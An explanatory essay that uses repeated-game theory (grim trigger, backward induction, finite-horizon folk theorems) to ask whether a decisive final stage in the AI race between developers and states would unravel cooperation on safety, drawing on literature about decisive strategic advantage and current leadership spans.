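# Whether a decisive final stage in AI development would unravel cooperation

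## Why repeated cooperation depends on a future

Companies and states that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete with one another, but each might prefer a world in which every developer tests its systems thoroughly, or builds them more slowly, to one in which none does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard account of how rivals can maintain such restraint without a court or government to enforce it. They deal with each other repeatedly, and a rival that breaks the restraint today is worse off later, when the others abandon it too.

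The threat of retaliation deters betrayal only if there will be a later chance to retaliate. Some writers have suggested that AI development could reach a stage that settles who wins for good. Rivals who foresaw such a stage could not use this threat to deter betrayal in it, and cooperation might then fail in the earlier stages as well. Whether it would fail depends on how the threat of retaliation normally sustains cooperation and how much future interaction that requires.

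### One round: restraint or haste

The argument is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game that dates from 1950. That year, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The name comes from a story Albert Tucker added later, in which two prisoners, held apart, each decide whether to confess.

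Each player can either cooperate, by keeping to a restraint that benefits both, or defect, by breaking it for their own gain. Four letters stand for a player's possible payoffs: T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Here T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what a real developer stands to gain.

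Suppose the players are two AI developers, A and B. A developer cooperates by showing restraint, such as finishing safety work before a release, and defects by rushing. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B shows restraint | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A hurries | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by hurrying. A does better by hurrying in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both hurry and each gets 1 when each could have had 3. This is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone.

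Applying this game to AI development assumes that both developers do better under mutual restraint than under mutual haste (R > P). The race model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the opposite order within a single round, where each player gets 2 when both are unsafe and 1 when both are safe. Game theorists call that game Deadlock. Mutual restraint becomes the better outcome in that model only when the players count the risk that builds up over the whole race. If developers see no such risk, they gain nothing from mutual restraint, so the threat of losing it gives them no reason to cooperate.

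### Many rounds: the price of betrayal

In a repeated game, players play the same round, called the stage game, many times, and each sees what the other did before, so a player can base its next move on the rival's last one. The simplest strategy of this kind for deterring betrayal is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. John Nash described it in a brief comment on Flood and Dresher's experiment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997).

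How much the threat matters depends on two quantities. The discount factor measures patience. If it is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now. The continuation probability is the chance of another round. Nash noticed that the two have the same effect, since a player has as much reason to neglect a payoff it will probably never collect as one it values little. Multiplying the two quantities gives a single factor, δ. A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 who sees a 60 per cent chance of another round has a δ of 0.54.

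Now suppose both developers play grim trigger, and A considers breaking the restraint. If A keeps to it, A receives 3 in this round, 3δ in expected present value from the next, 3δ² from the one after, and so on without end. That series adds up to 3/(1 − δ). If A defects, it takes 5 now, and from the next round on both defect, which brings A 1 per round and is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. Restraint pays at least as well when

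3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so δ ≥ 0.5. In letters the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator of the threshold is the defector's immediate gain, here 2, and the denominator is the drop in payoff from the round of betrayal to the rounds of punishment, here 4. If the temptation rose from 5 to 9 and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Two perfectly patient developers need at least an even chance of another round to sustain cooperation. At exactly even odds, they expect two rounds, including the present one. If their discount factor is 0.9, they need at least about a 56 per cent chance of another round.

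A threat deters only if the player who makes it would carry it out. Game theorists test this by checking whether the players' strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy at any point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. Grim trigger passes this test because carrying out the threat is in the punisher's own interest. After a defection, each developer expects the other to hurry in every later round, and a developer facing a rival who always hurries gets 1 from hurrying and 0 from restraint.

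Tit for tat, the better-known strategy of cooperating first and then copying the rival's last move, generally fails this test. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and each alternates between payoffs of 5 and 0. With these payoffs, the wronged player does better to keep cooperating than to retaliate whenever δ is above two thirds, and a rival who knows this has less to fear. Strategies gentler than grim trigger can also sustain restraint, but none works at a lower δ. A player can guarantee at least 1 per round by always defecting, and grim trigger already holds the offender to 1 in every later round. No threat that relies on later rounds can therefore keep both developers to restraint in every round when δ is below 0.5.

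The calculation also assumes that B notices A's haste before making its next move. If B needed one more round to notice, A would collect the temptation payoff twice before the punishment began, and the threshold would rise to about 0.71. A "round" is therefore best understood as the time rivals take to see and respond to each other's actions.

### Possible, but not assured

A δ above 0.5 makes lasting restraint possible but not necessarily likely, because the same game has other equilibria. Constant defection is an equilibrium at every value of δ, because a developer that is sure its rival will always hurry can do no better than hurry too.

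The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If the players give the future enough weight, nearly any pattern of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the other could hold it down to. In this game that minimum is 1. Steady restraint exceeds it, with an average of 3 each, and so does alternating between a round of joint restraint and a round of joint haste, with an average of 2 each. Unequal arrangements can exceed it too. If both show restraint in two rounds out of three and A alone hurries in the third, A averages about 3.7 and B averages 2. A sufficiently patient B would accept this if the alternative were unending haste.

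The theorem therefore shows that cooperation can occur, but not that it will. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) extends this point from payoffs to behavior. It shows that perfect equilibrium puts virtually no restriction on what an observer might see over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. The theory is consistent with two AI developers either showing restraint or racing for ten years.

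Developers may fail to show restraint even with a long future ahead, because they may have settled into one of the bad equilibria. But if the future is too short, steady restraint is impossible, at least for rivals who care only about these payoffs and face no threat except each other's retaliation.

### Reciprocity between AI companies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gave an early account of how this applies to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They started from the premise that safety work takes time and money, which matters more when being first is valuable. A company that cuts its safety work improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. If they all do, they end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. That outcome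 corresponds to P in the table above.

They count a company as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and as defecting if its investment falls below that level. Companies that cooperate in this way can still compete over research and products.

Askell and colleagues then asked when a company would cooperate, given how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. They identified five factors that help: trust that the rival will cooperate, a large shared gain from cooperating (a high R), little exposure if the rival defects (an S that is not too low), little advantage in exploiting a cooperative rival (a low T) and a heavy shared loss when everyone defects (a low P). R, T and P also appear in the threshold (T − R)/(T − P), which falls when R is higher or when T or P is lower. Trust and exposure do not appear there because the threshold was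 derived assuming that the rival was playing grim trigger.

In a single round with the payoffs used here, trust doesn't help, because a developer earns more by hurrying even when it is certain that its rival will show restraint. Askell and colleagues observed that when the game is repeated, the promise of reciprocity raises the value of cooperating today and the threat of retaliation lowers the value of betrayal, so the game may come to resemble a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each prefers the stag as long as the other will join in, so the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the partner.

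Suppose a developer chooses once between grim trigger and constant haste, and its rival follows one or the other. For the payoffs used here, the last column shows how likely the rival must be to follow grim trigger for restraint to be worth trying.

| δ | Total from lasting restraint | Total from defecting at once on a grim-trigger rival | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | no amount is enough |
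| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | certainty |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 6% |

When the future is long, a developer can reasonably try restraint even with a rival it thinks will very probably cheat, because it loses only one round by finding out. As the future shortens, the trust needed to justify restraint rises steeply, reaching certainty at δ = 0.5, the threshold where cooperation becomes impossible. Restraint between wary rivals could therefore break down well before δ falls that far.

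Askell and colleagues argue that a real race to the bottom on safety would unfold over many interactions, which gives players reason to cooperate early, both to build trust and to avoid retaliation. They therefore think single-round models are more likely to understate the prospects for cooperation than to overstate them. They acknowledge that their own model leaves out several complications: investment in safety comes in degrees, a company may underinvest without meaning to, and it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement. The last of these matters most for a strategy like grim trigger, because players must recognise a breach before they can respond to it.

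A regulator can do some of the punishing that would otherwise fall to rivals. Askell and colleagues pointed to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects nuclear plants and has a better reputation than the chemical industry's programme of self-regulation. They suggested that this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions. A fine can deter an offence that the threat of retaliation by rivals would not. Like retaliation, though, a fine comes after the offence, so it works only if the regulator can still enforce it against the offender at that point.

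Work on AI races still draws on the paper, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lists it among its references. A footnote in the earlier paper says its optimism might not hold if AI progress were very rapid, because responsible development might then be more like a one-shot game than a repeated one, and developers would have less reason to cooperate. The paper does not assume that this will happen. It calls the case for a definitive endpoint speculative and suggests that AI development might instead be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead without ever reaching an end. Companies in such a race would always have another round in which to retaliate.

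A decisive final stage, by contrast, would give its winner a lasting advantage that the loser could neither reverse nor punish. In that stage δ would in effect be zero, whatever it had been before, and each developer would again face the single-round game, where haste yields 5 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if it does not. The claim to be tested is that such a stage would remove the future that repeated cooperation depends on, and that developers who saw it coming would have no reason to show restraint in the earlier stages either.

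## How a known last round undoes cooperation

Suppose A and B, the two developers from the earlier examples, will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, and both know it. Neither discounts the future. If they cooperated throughout, each would collect 30. Backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move back to its first, implies that they will defect in every round and collect 10 each.

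### From round 10 back to round 1

Round 10 is the last, so neither developer can punish the other for defecting in it. Whatever happened earlier, they are playing the single-round game, so both defect and each gets 1.

In round 9, both developers can foresee that they will defect in round 10 and get 1 each, whatever they do now. Adding that 1 to every possible payoff in round 9 doesn't change which choice is better. Over the two rounds, a developer gets 6 by defecting and 4 by cooperating if its rival cooperates, and 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating if its rival defects. Both therefore defect in round 9 too. In round 8, each can count on 2 from the remaining rounds and defects for the same reason. The reasoning repeats back to round 1, where each can count on 9 from later rounds however either behaves. Cooperation collapses in every round because the players expect it to fail in the last,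 which game theorists call unraveling.

More patience wouldn't help, since the developers in this example are already perfectly patient. A longer game wouldn't help either, because cooperation would unravel over a thousand rounds just as it does over ten, leaving each developer with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

The result is also the same if the developers can make threats that nobody would want to carry out. In the last round in which either developer cooperates, the one cooperating expects 1 from each later round, because both will defect in all of them. If it defected instead, it would gain at once, and its rival could do nothing worse in response than defect in the later rounds, which the rival was going to do anyway.

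The argument rests on three assumptions. One is that the end is common knowledge, meaning that both developers know which round is the last, both know that the other knows, and so on. If A knew that round 10 was the last but believed that B expected more rounds, A might think B would still cooperate in round 10, and would have a reason to keep B's goodwill through round 9. Real developers may not know which round will be the last, and that uncertainty can make the threat of retaliation partly effective again.

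The argument also assumes common knowledge of rationality, where a rational player is one that chooses whatever brings it the higher total payoff. The longer the game, the more of this knowledge the argument requires. To defect in round 10, a developer only has to be rational. To conclude in round 9 that B's next move is already settled, A must also know that B is rational. In round 8, A must also know that B knows that A is rational. Each earlier round adds a layer of knowledge, so a ten-round game requires nine layers and a hundred-round game requires 99.

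The remaining assumption is that the stage game has only one equilibrium. Rational players can therefore play round 10 in only one way, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

### The chain store

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made this argument about the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Games and Decisions* (1957), an early game theory textbook. In 1978, the economist Reinhard Selten used an example, the chain store paradox, to show how strange the argument's conclusions could be.

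A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market. If a competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0. In the twentieth town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it will share, and the competitor enters. The nineteenth competitor can see that a price war in its own town would not keep the twentieth out, so it expects the chain to share and enters too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so every competitor enters and the chain gets 40 in total.

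A chain that ignored this reasoning and resolved to fight every entrant in the first 17 towns might do much better. If the threat kept all 17 competitors out, the chain would earn 91. Even if ten entered and met a price war, it would earn 41. Selten accepted the induction as correct game theory but thought deterrence was acceptable by the kind of reasoning people actually use. Later work on reputation showed that a small doubt about the chain's motives can make fighting rational even in the strict sense.

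Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed a different way to avoid this unraveling. He argued that a player should treat such a game as an individual decision problem, assigning a probability to every later choice and reasoning backward from those probabilities. This can change the result in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, because a player no longer treats the other's defection in the last round as certain. Suppose A is sure that B will cooperate in round 9. A also believes that B will cooperate in round 10 with probability q if A cooperates now, and will certainly defect if A doesn't. A plans to defect in round 10 either way. Betraying B in round 9 gains A 2 immediately but lowers A's expected payoff in round 10 by 4q, so A does better to cooperate in round 9 if q is above one half.

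### When the last round can go more than one way

Cooperation can survive a known last round, even among players who are certain of each other's rationality, if that round has more than one equilibrium. For example, each developer might be able to cooperate (C), defect (D), or start an all-out fight that hurts both sides (W). Payoffs are listed with A's first.

| | B plays C | B plays D | B plays W |
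|---|---|---|---|
| A plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, −1 |
| A plays D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, −1 |
| A plays W | −1, −3 | −1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Mutual defection, (D,D), is still an equilibrium, since a developer whose rival plays D gets 1 from D and less from anything else. But (W,W) is now an equilibrium too, because a developer whose rival plays W gets −2 from W and −3 from anything else.

Suppose the developers play this game twice, without discounting. Their plan is to cooperate in round 1, then play (D,D) in round 2 if both cooperated and (W,W) if either did not. A developer that keeps to the plan gets 3 and then 1, a total of 4. One that defects in round 1 gets 5 and then −2, a total of 3. Defecting gains 2 in round 1 but loses 3 in round 2, so both cooperate in round 1 even though they know that round 2 is the last. The threat to play W is credible in the game-theoretic sense, because a developer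 that expects its rival to play W can do no better than play W itself.

One such final round can sustain many rounds of cooperation. In a ten-round game, the developers can cooperate through round 9 and play (D,D) in round 10. If anyone defects before round 10, they play (D,D) from then through round 9 and (W,W) in round 10. As before, a developer that defects in round 9 gains 2 and then loses 3 in round 10. One that defects earlier loses even more, because it also forfeits the remaining rounds of cooperation. Each developer earns 28 in total, compared with 10 in the game without W.

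*Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) proved a counterpart of the folk theorem for games with a known end. Under weak conditions, if the game is long enough, its subgame-perfect equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any average payoffs that the folk theorem allows in an endless game. The main condition is that every player gets different payoffs in different equilibria of the stage game, so that the others can threaten it with a lower payoff. In the game with W, a player can hold its rival to −2, so the theorem also allows outcomes far worse than the 1 per round from ordinary defection.

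Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found that a weaker condition is enough. Only one player needs to have two different equilibrium payoffs at the start. The threat of the lower payoff can induce that player to act against its immediate interest in earlier rounds. Those actions can reward or punish a second player, whose behavior can then influence a third. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet even this condition, because its only equilibrium gives each player a single equilibrium payoff.

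The earlier rounds need not contain the action W. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, divide any repeated game into a run of ordinary rounds and an "end-game". They ask how much each player would lose if the end-game moved from a better equilibrium to a worse one. The players can sustain cooperation before the end-game if that loss exceeds what a player could gain by defecting once from some outcome that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the ordinary rounds. Here the loss is 3 and the gain is 2. On this view, whether there is a last round matters less than whether the players can threaten each other with a worse equilibrium in it.

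Benoît and Krishna argue that other proposals for rescuing cooperation create the same kind of threat. One, which goes back to the economist Roy Radner, assumes that players ignore small gains. A developer whose rival will cooperate to the very end can gain 2 by defecting in round 10, on top of the 30 it would get anyway, and it might not bother. This is plausible for a long series of similar rounds, but much less so if the last round settles who wins for good, because the gain from defecting in that round would then be very large.

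Rivals might be able to choose how recklessly to fight a decisive final stage of AI development. If they could fight it in only one way, it would resemble round 10 of the ordinary game. With two ways, D could stand for a full-speed race with some basic safeguards and no sabotage, and W for a race with sabotage and no safeguards. If developers expected the milder race after years of restraint and the reckless one after a betrayal, they would have a reason to cooperate until the final stage, though not during it.

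This works only if the payoffs meet two conditions. First, recklessness must be the best response to recklessness. If a developer facing a reckless rival got −1 by keeping its own safeguards, instead of −3, it would keep them, and the threat would not be credible. Second, recklessness must be a poor response to a milder rival. If a developer that played W against D got 2 instead of −1, because the more reckless side was more likely to win something valuable, (D,D) would no longer be an equilibrium. (W,W) would then be the last stage's only equilibrium, and cooperation would unravel as before, with a worse outcome.

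A developer has to discover its rival's betrayal before the final stage begins in order to respond to it there. If the players discount the second round, or doubt that it will come, the expected loss of 3 shrinks to 3δ. In the two-round example, δ must then be at least two thirds, compared with the 0.5 that grim trigger needs in an endless game.

The threat to play W after a betrayal also fails to deter defection if the developers can talk before the final stage. After a betrayal, both would prefer (D,D), where each gets a payoff of 1, to (W,W), where each gets −2. They therefore have good reason to forgive the betrayal and agree on the milder race, and a developer that foresees this can defect without fear of W. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, studied which equilibria survive this kind of bargaining. They found that as the game gets longer, the surviving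 average payoffs shrink either to a single point or to a connected set of efficient outcomes, meaning outcomes in which no player can do better without another doing worse. In the game with W, they shrink to a single point. The developers would always settle on (D,D) in the last round, which fixes its outcome again, so cooperation unravels.

A punishment is more credible if it benefits the injured party. For example, the final stage might have two equilibria, one giving A 6 and B 1, and the other giving A 1 and B 6. After mutual cooperation in round 1, the developers toss a coin to choose between them, so each expects 3.5. If one defects, they play the equilibrium that favors the other. The defector gains 2 in round 1 but loses 2.5 in the final stage, and its rival has no reason to forgive because it is now due to receive 6. For AI developers, such a punishment would have to weaken the offender's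 position in the final stage and strengthen the injured rival's. Making the final stage more dangerous for both would not be enough if they could agree to avoid the danger.

### What to expect after a surprise

Kamiński (2017) recounts how the chain store paradox and similar games drew criticism of backward induction from the late 1970s. In the following decade, several philosophers and economists attacked the assumption that rationality is common knowledge. They pointed out that the induction depends on claims about situations that, by its own conclusion, will never arise. A defects in round 1 because of what B would do in round 2 if A cooperated. But B knows that a rational A will defect, so it is unclear what B should think if A cooperates.

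The usual argument assumes that B would disregard the surprise and still expect A to be rational. This assumption seems stranger the longer the surprises continue. After eight rounds of cooperation, each developer must still be certain that the other will defect in round 9, although it has never defected before. Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, argued that players are not justified in assuming that they will believe each other to be rational in later rounds. Without that belief, B might take A's cooperation as a sign that A will keep cooperating, and cooperate too.

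A might then cooperate in round 1 to make B doubt the standard prediction. A would lose at most 1 if B defected in that round, and each later round of mutual cooperation would give A 2 more than mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics therefore concluded that the standard assumptions are inconsistent or self-defeating, because they seem to imply both that a player should always defect and that it would do better if it didn't.

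One reply is that the induction works under a weaker assumption. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) reconstructs it so that the players need not believe they will be rational later, as long as they don't believe they will be irrational. On this version, two players who are rational at the outset would decide to defect throughout, although they might revise that decision if something unexpected happened. This defends the prediction for the start of the game but leaves open what a player should do after a rival makes an unexpected move.

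Most of the formal debate concerns games in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move, unlike the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose simultaneously in each round. A simpler example is a version of Rosenthal's centipede game. Five one-dollar bills lie on a table, and two players, Ann and Bob, take turns removing one or two of them. The game ends when someone takes two bills or the stack runs out. If both always took one, Ann would end up with three dollars and Bob with two. But Bob would do better to take two when only two were left, so Ann should take two on the turn before that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn. By backward induction, Ann takes two bills on her first move, so Bob gets nothing and three bills stay on the table.

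Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny argued that the players can't keep common knowledge of rationality once one of them departs from this path. If Ann takes only one bill, Bob has seen her do something he knew a rational Ann would not do, so something he thought he knew was false. He can't then use common knowledge of rationality to choose his next move, but the argument for Ann's opening move depends on him doing so.

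Aumann (1995) gave the best-known defense of backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*. He proved that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of this kind, play reaches the outcome that backward induction predicts. He assumed that players plan rationally for every point in the game, including those they know from the start won't arise.

Critics have questioned what it means to plan for a situation that one knows is impossible. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, rejected this objection but also showed that cooperation fails in the centipede game even without the disputed assumption. It is enough that, at the start, the players have common knowledge that everyone will choose rationally at the points they actually reach. Under this condition, the player with the last possible turn would end the game there. The player who moves just before would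 know this and do better to end the game first, so the last possible turn can only be the opening move. The proof doesn't require knowing what anyone would do after an irrational move, but it relies on the payoffs of the centipede game and doesn't apply to all games with turns.

Binmore, who had challenged backward induction in 1987, was not persuaded by Aumann's general theorem. He maintained that rational players would not necessarily keep to the predicted strategy after someone had deviated from it. He argued that if we cannot infer what players would do after a deviation, we also cannot infer whether it is rational to follow the predicted path.

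The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction, apparently contradicting Aumann. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) showed that both results can hold, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret the statement "if the player were to reach this point, it would be rational" differently. Aumann assumes that players assess each possible move with the knowledge they had at the start. Stalnaker allows an unexpected move to change what a player believes about its rival, and counts a choice as rational if it makes sense given the revised beliefs.

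Changing beliefs do not always favor cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* describes a small game of Halpern's in which backward induction leads both players to their joint payoff of 3. The opening player can still rationally end the game at once, because she expects continuing would make her partner unsure of her next move. The players then lose a good outcome because the induction fails.

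Later defenders of backward induction relied on a narrower assumption, common knowledge of future rationality. Whatever has happened so far, players treat the rest of the game as a new one and assume that everyone will be rational from then on. This avoids the contradiction that Bicchieri and Reny identified, because players don't have to explain past moves. But it also means that players never learn from those moves. Ignoring one odd move might be reasonable, but it is harder to justify when a rival has made the same kind of unexpected move many times.

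In *Rationality and backward induction*, Binmore (1997) argued that how an unexpected move should be interpreted depends on its context, which the formal models leave out. He later accepted in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) that Aumann's claim holds if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted. For AI developers, the context might include whether a rival that kept to a restraint had announced the policy in advance and had accepted losses for it before. A developer could reasonably cooperate for a while longer if it took the restraint for a settled policy, but would expect the restraint to end if it took it for an oversight.

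Even so, if the final stage is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, defecting there leaves a developer better off whatever it believes about its rival's rationality. The dispute is only about how many earlier stages cooperation would also break down in.

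## What would make a stage of AI development final

The rules of the ten-round game make round 10 the last, but no rule ends AI development. A stage of development could play the same role as round 10 only if it settled the contest between the rivals, nobody could reverse the result, the loser could not punish the winner afterwards, and the rivals recognised the stage when it came. Any of these four properties can be missing while the others hold, and the effect on cooperation depends on which one is missing.

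### When a property is missing

If a stage does not settle the contest, it is an ordinary round, and the threat of retaliation in later rounds still deters defection. A major advance might increase the temptation to defect in that round, and so raise the δ needed for restraint, but developers would have no certain breakdown of cooperation to reason backward from.

A stage may also settle the contest only for a time. Suppose A breaks the restraint and gains a lead that lasts k rounds. In each of those rounds A gets 5 and B, which cannot yet respond, gets 0. Then B catches up, both defect from then on, and each gets 1 per round. Restraint pays A at least as well when

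3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 0.5. A one-round lead gives the familiar threshold of 0.5, and a two-round lead has the same effect as a one-round delay in noticing a betrayal. A lead of five rounds raises the threshold to 0.87 and one of ten rounds to 0.93. If the lead lasts forever, no δ below 1 is enough. Irreversibility therefore comes in degrees, and a long but temporary lead can do nearly as much damage to cooperation as a permanent one.

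A loser that can never catch up may still be able to hurt the winner. In a last round with the usual payoffs, A gains 2 by defecting on a cooperative rival, so an expected punishment of more than 2 would deter it. If the punishment would lower A's payoff by 20, a chance of more than 10 per cent that B carries it out would be enough. With a large prize for winning, the punishment would have to be larger or more likely. Making the threat credible is harder, because if retaliating would also ruin B, B has little reason to do it once the contest is over, and A may not believe the threat.

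If neither developer recognises the final stage, both will treat it as an ordinary round and may cooperate in it. If only A recognises it, A can defect and leave B with 0, and B's fear of this could weaken restraint earlier. If both are sure that a stage is the last when it isn't, they will defect in it, and cooperation will unravel in the earlier stages, just as it would if they were right.

### The case for a decisive stage

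The usual term for this prospect is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition of it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" their holder "to achieve complete world domination". A party with that much power could shut down its rivals' projects and disarm them. Its victory would settle the contest, and the losers could not reverse or punish it. The definition does not imply that anyone would foresee this stage.

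Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, could be militarily decisive. He expects it to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then be worth decades of ordinary development. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, but no great advantage in numbers, destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, compared with more than 3,000 for Iraq.

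Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the example doesn't show whether a technological lead could defeat a nuclear-armed state. Aschenbrenner thinks it could. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and automated factories might build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He finds it plausible that, if AI progress became fast enough, a lead of only months would be decisive. He concludes that an arms control agreement would be extremely unstable around that time, because each side would be tempted to break out and would fear that the other was about to.

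A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the same prospect as a change in how long the winner has the technology to itself. It says this period would be close to infinite for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people across all mental work. In the calculation above, k would then be so large that hardly any δ could sustain restraint.

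A short lead in AI could grow into a long one if AI does AI research, because a developer with a better model would have better automated researchers to help it build the next model sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collected signs that this has begun. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in six months. In a test of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. The paper suggests that if progress accelerated sharply, a small gap in technical skill between developers could lead to a large gap in power.

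### What a loser could still do

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step would be decisive. If AI advances through a series of capability levels, a developer at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then need a wide lead, which a follower could prevent in several ways. Catching up may cost less than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's. A state could also steal the leader's model. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would protect them against a determined effort by a well-resourced state.

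A lead in AI also has to become a lead in weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think an AI lead is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, and slow progress in robotics could hold back their manufacture. JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, raise a similar objection. According to a summary in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), they argue that forecasts of transformed technology often rely on AI models becoming more capable and neglect how hard the technology would be to build.

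*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) most directly challenges the idea of a stage without punishment. It argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power only if it brought a sudden leap in military capability and defeated the rival's nuclear deterrent. If the improvement were gradual, rivals would see the danger and could keep pace or intervene. But a state that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the superintelligence is built.

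Spying also creates a dilemma for the leader, because rivals may keep up if they can steal its research and have more reason to attack if they cannot. Katzke and Futerman think a country can avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals fail to grasp what superintelligence means, it hides its progress from them, or they think their chance of winning is good enough to let the race continue. The last condition requires a close race, which is hard to reconcile with a comfortable lead.

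The last round changes if the losing side can attack before it ends. Retaliating after a total defeat might gain the loser nothing, but sabotaging the leader's project in time could preserve the loser's independence, so a threat of sabotage is more credible. The threat deters the leader only if the leader believes that the rival will notice the project in time and can do enough damage to it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that specialists disagree about how secure a lead would be even if rivals did not attack. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

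These replies concern states. A company that loses to another cannot retaliate with missiles, but both normally answer to governments that could punish the winner. The victory would be fully final only if those governments could not, or would not, act against the winner.

The payoffs in the last round might also differ from those used here. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a side that races alone gets 4, and each side gets 3 if both hold back. Because they doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage, they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, so neither side gains by racing against a rival that holds back. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, and the prisoner's dilemma would return if winning were worth slightly more.

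Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion while granting that superintelligence would be decisive. They argue that war, loss of control over the system and a dangerous concentration of power at home would make racing so harmful that each state would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do so. This is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint gives each side a payoff of 10 and mutual racing gives each 1. Their argument also requires a state to do worse by holding back alone than by racing, so suppose that a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. A known last round need not undo cooperation in such a game, because mutual restraint is an equilibrium even with no further rounds to come.

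### Short leads today

No developer has recently stayed ahead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models into one score, for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median is for individual models, so a company can stay ahead for longer if one of its models overtakes another.

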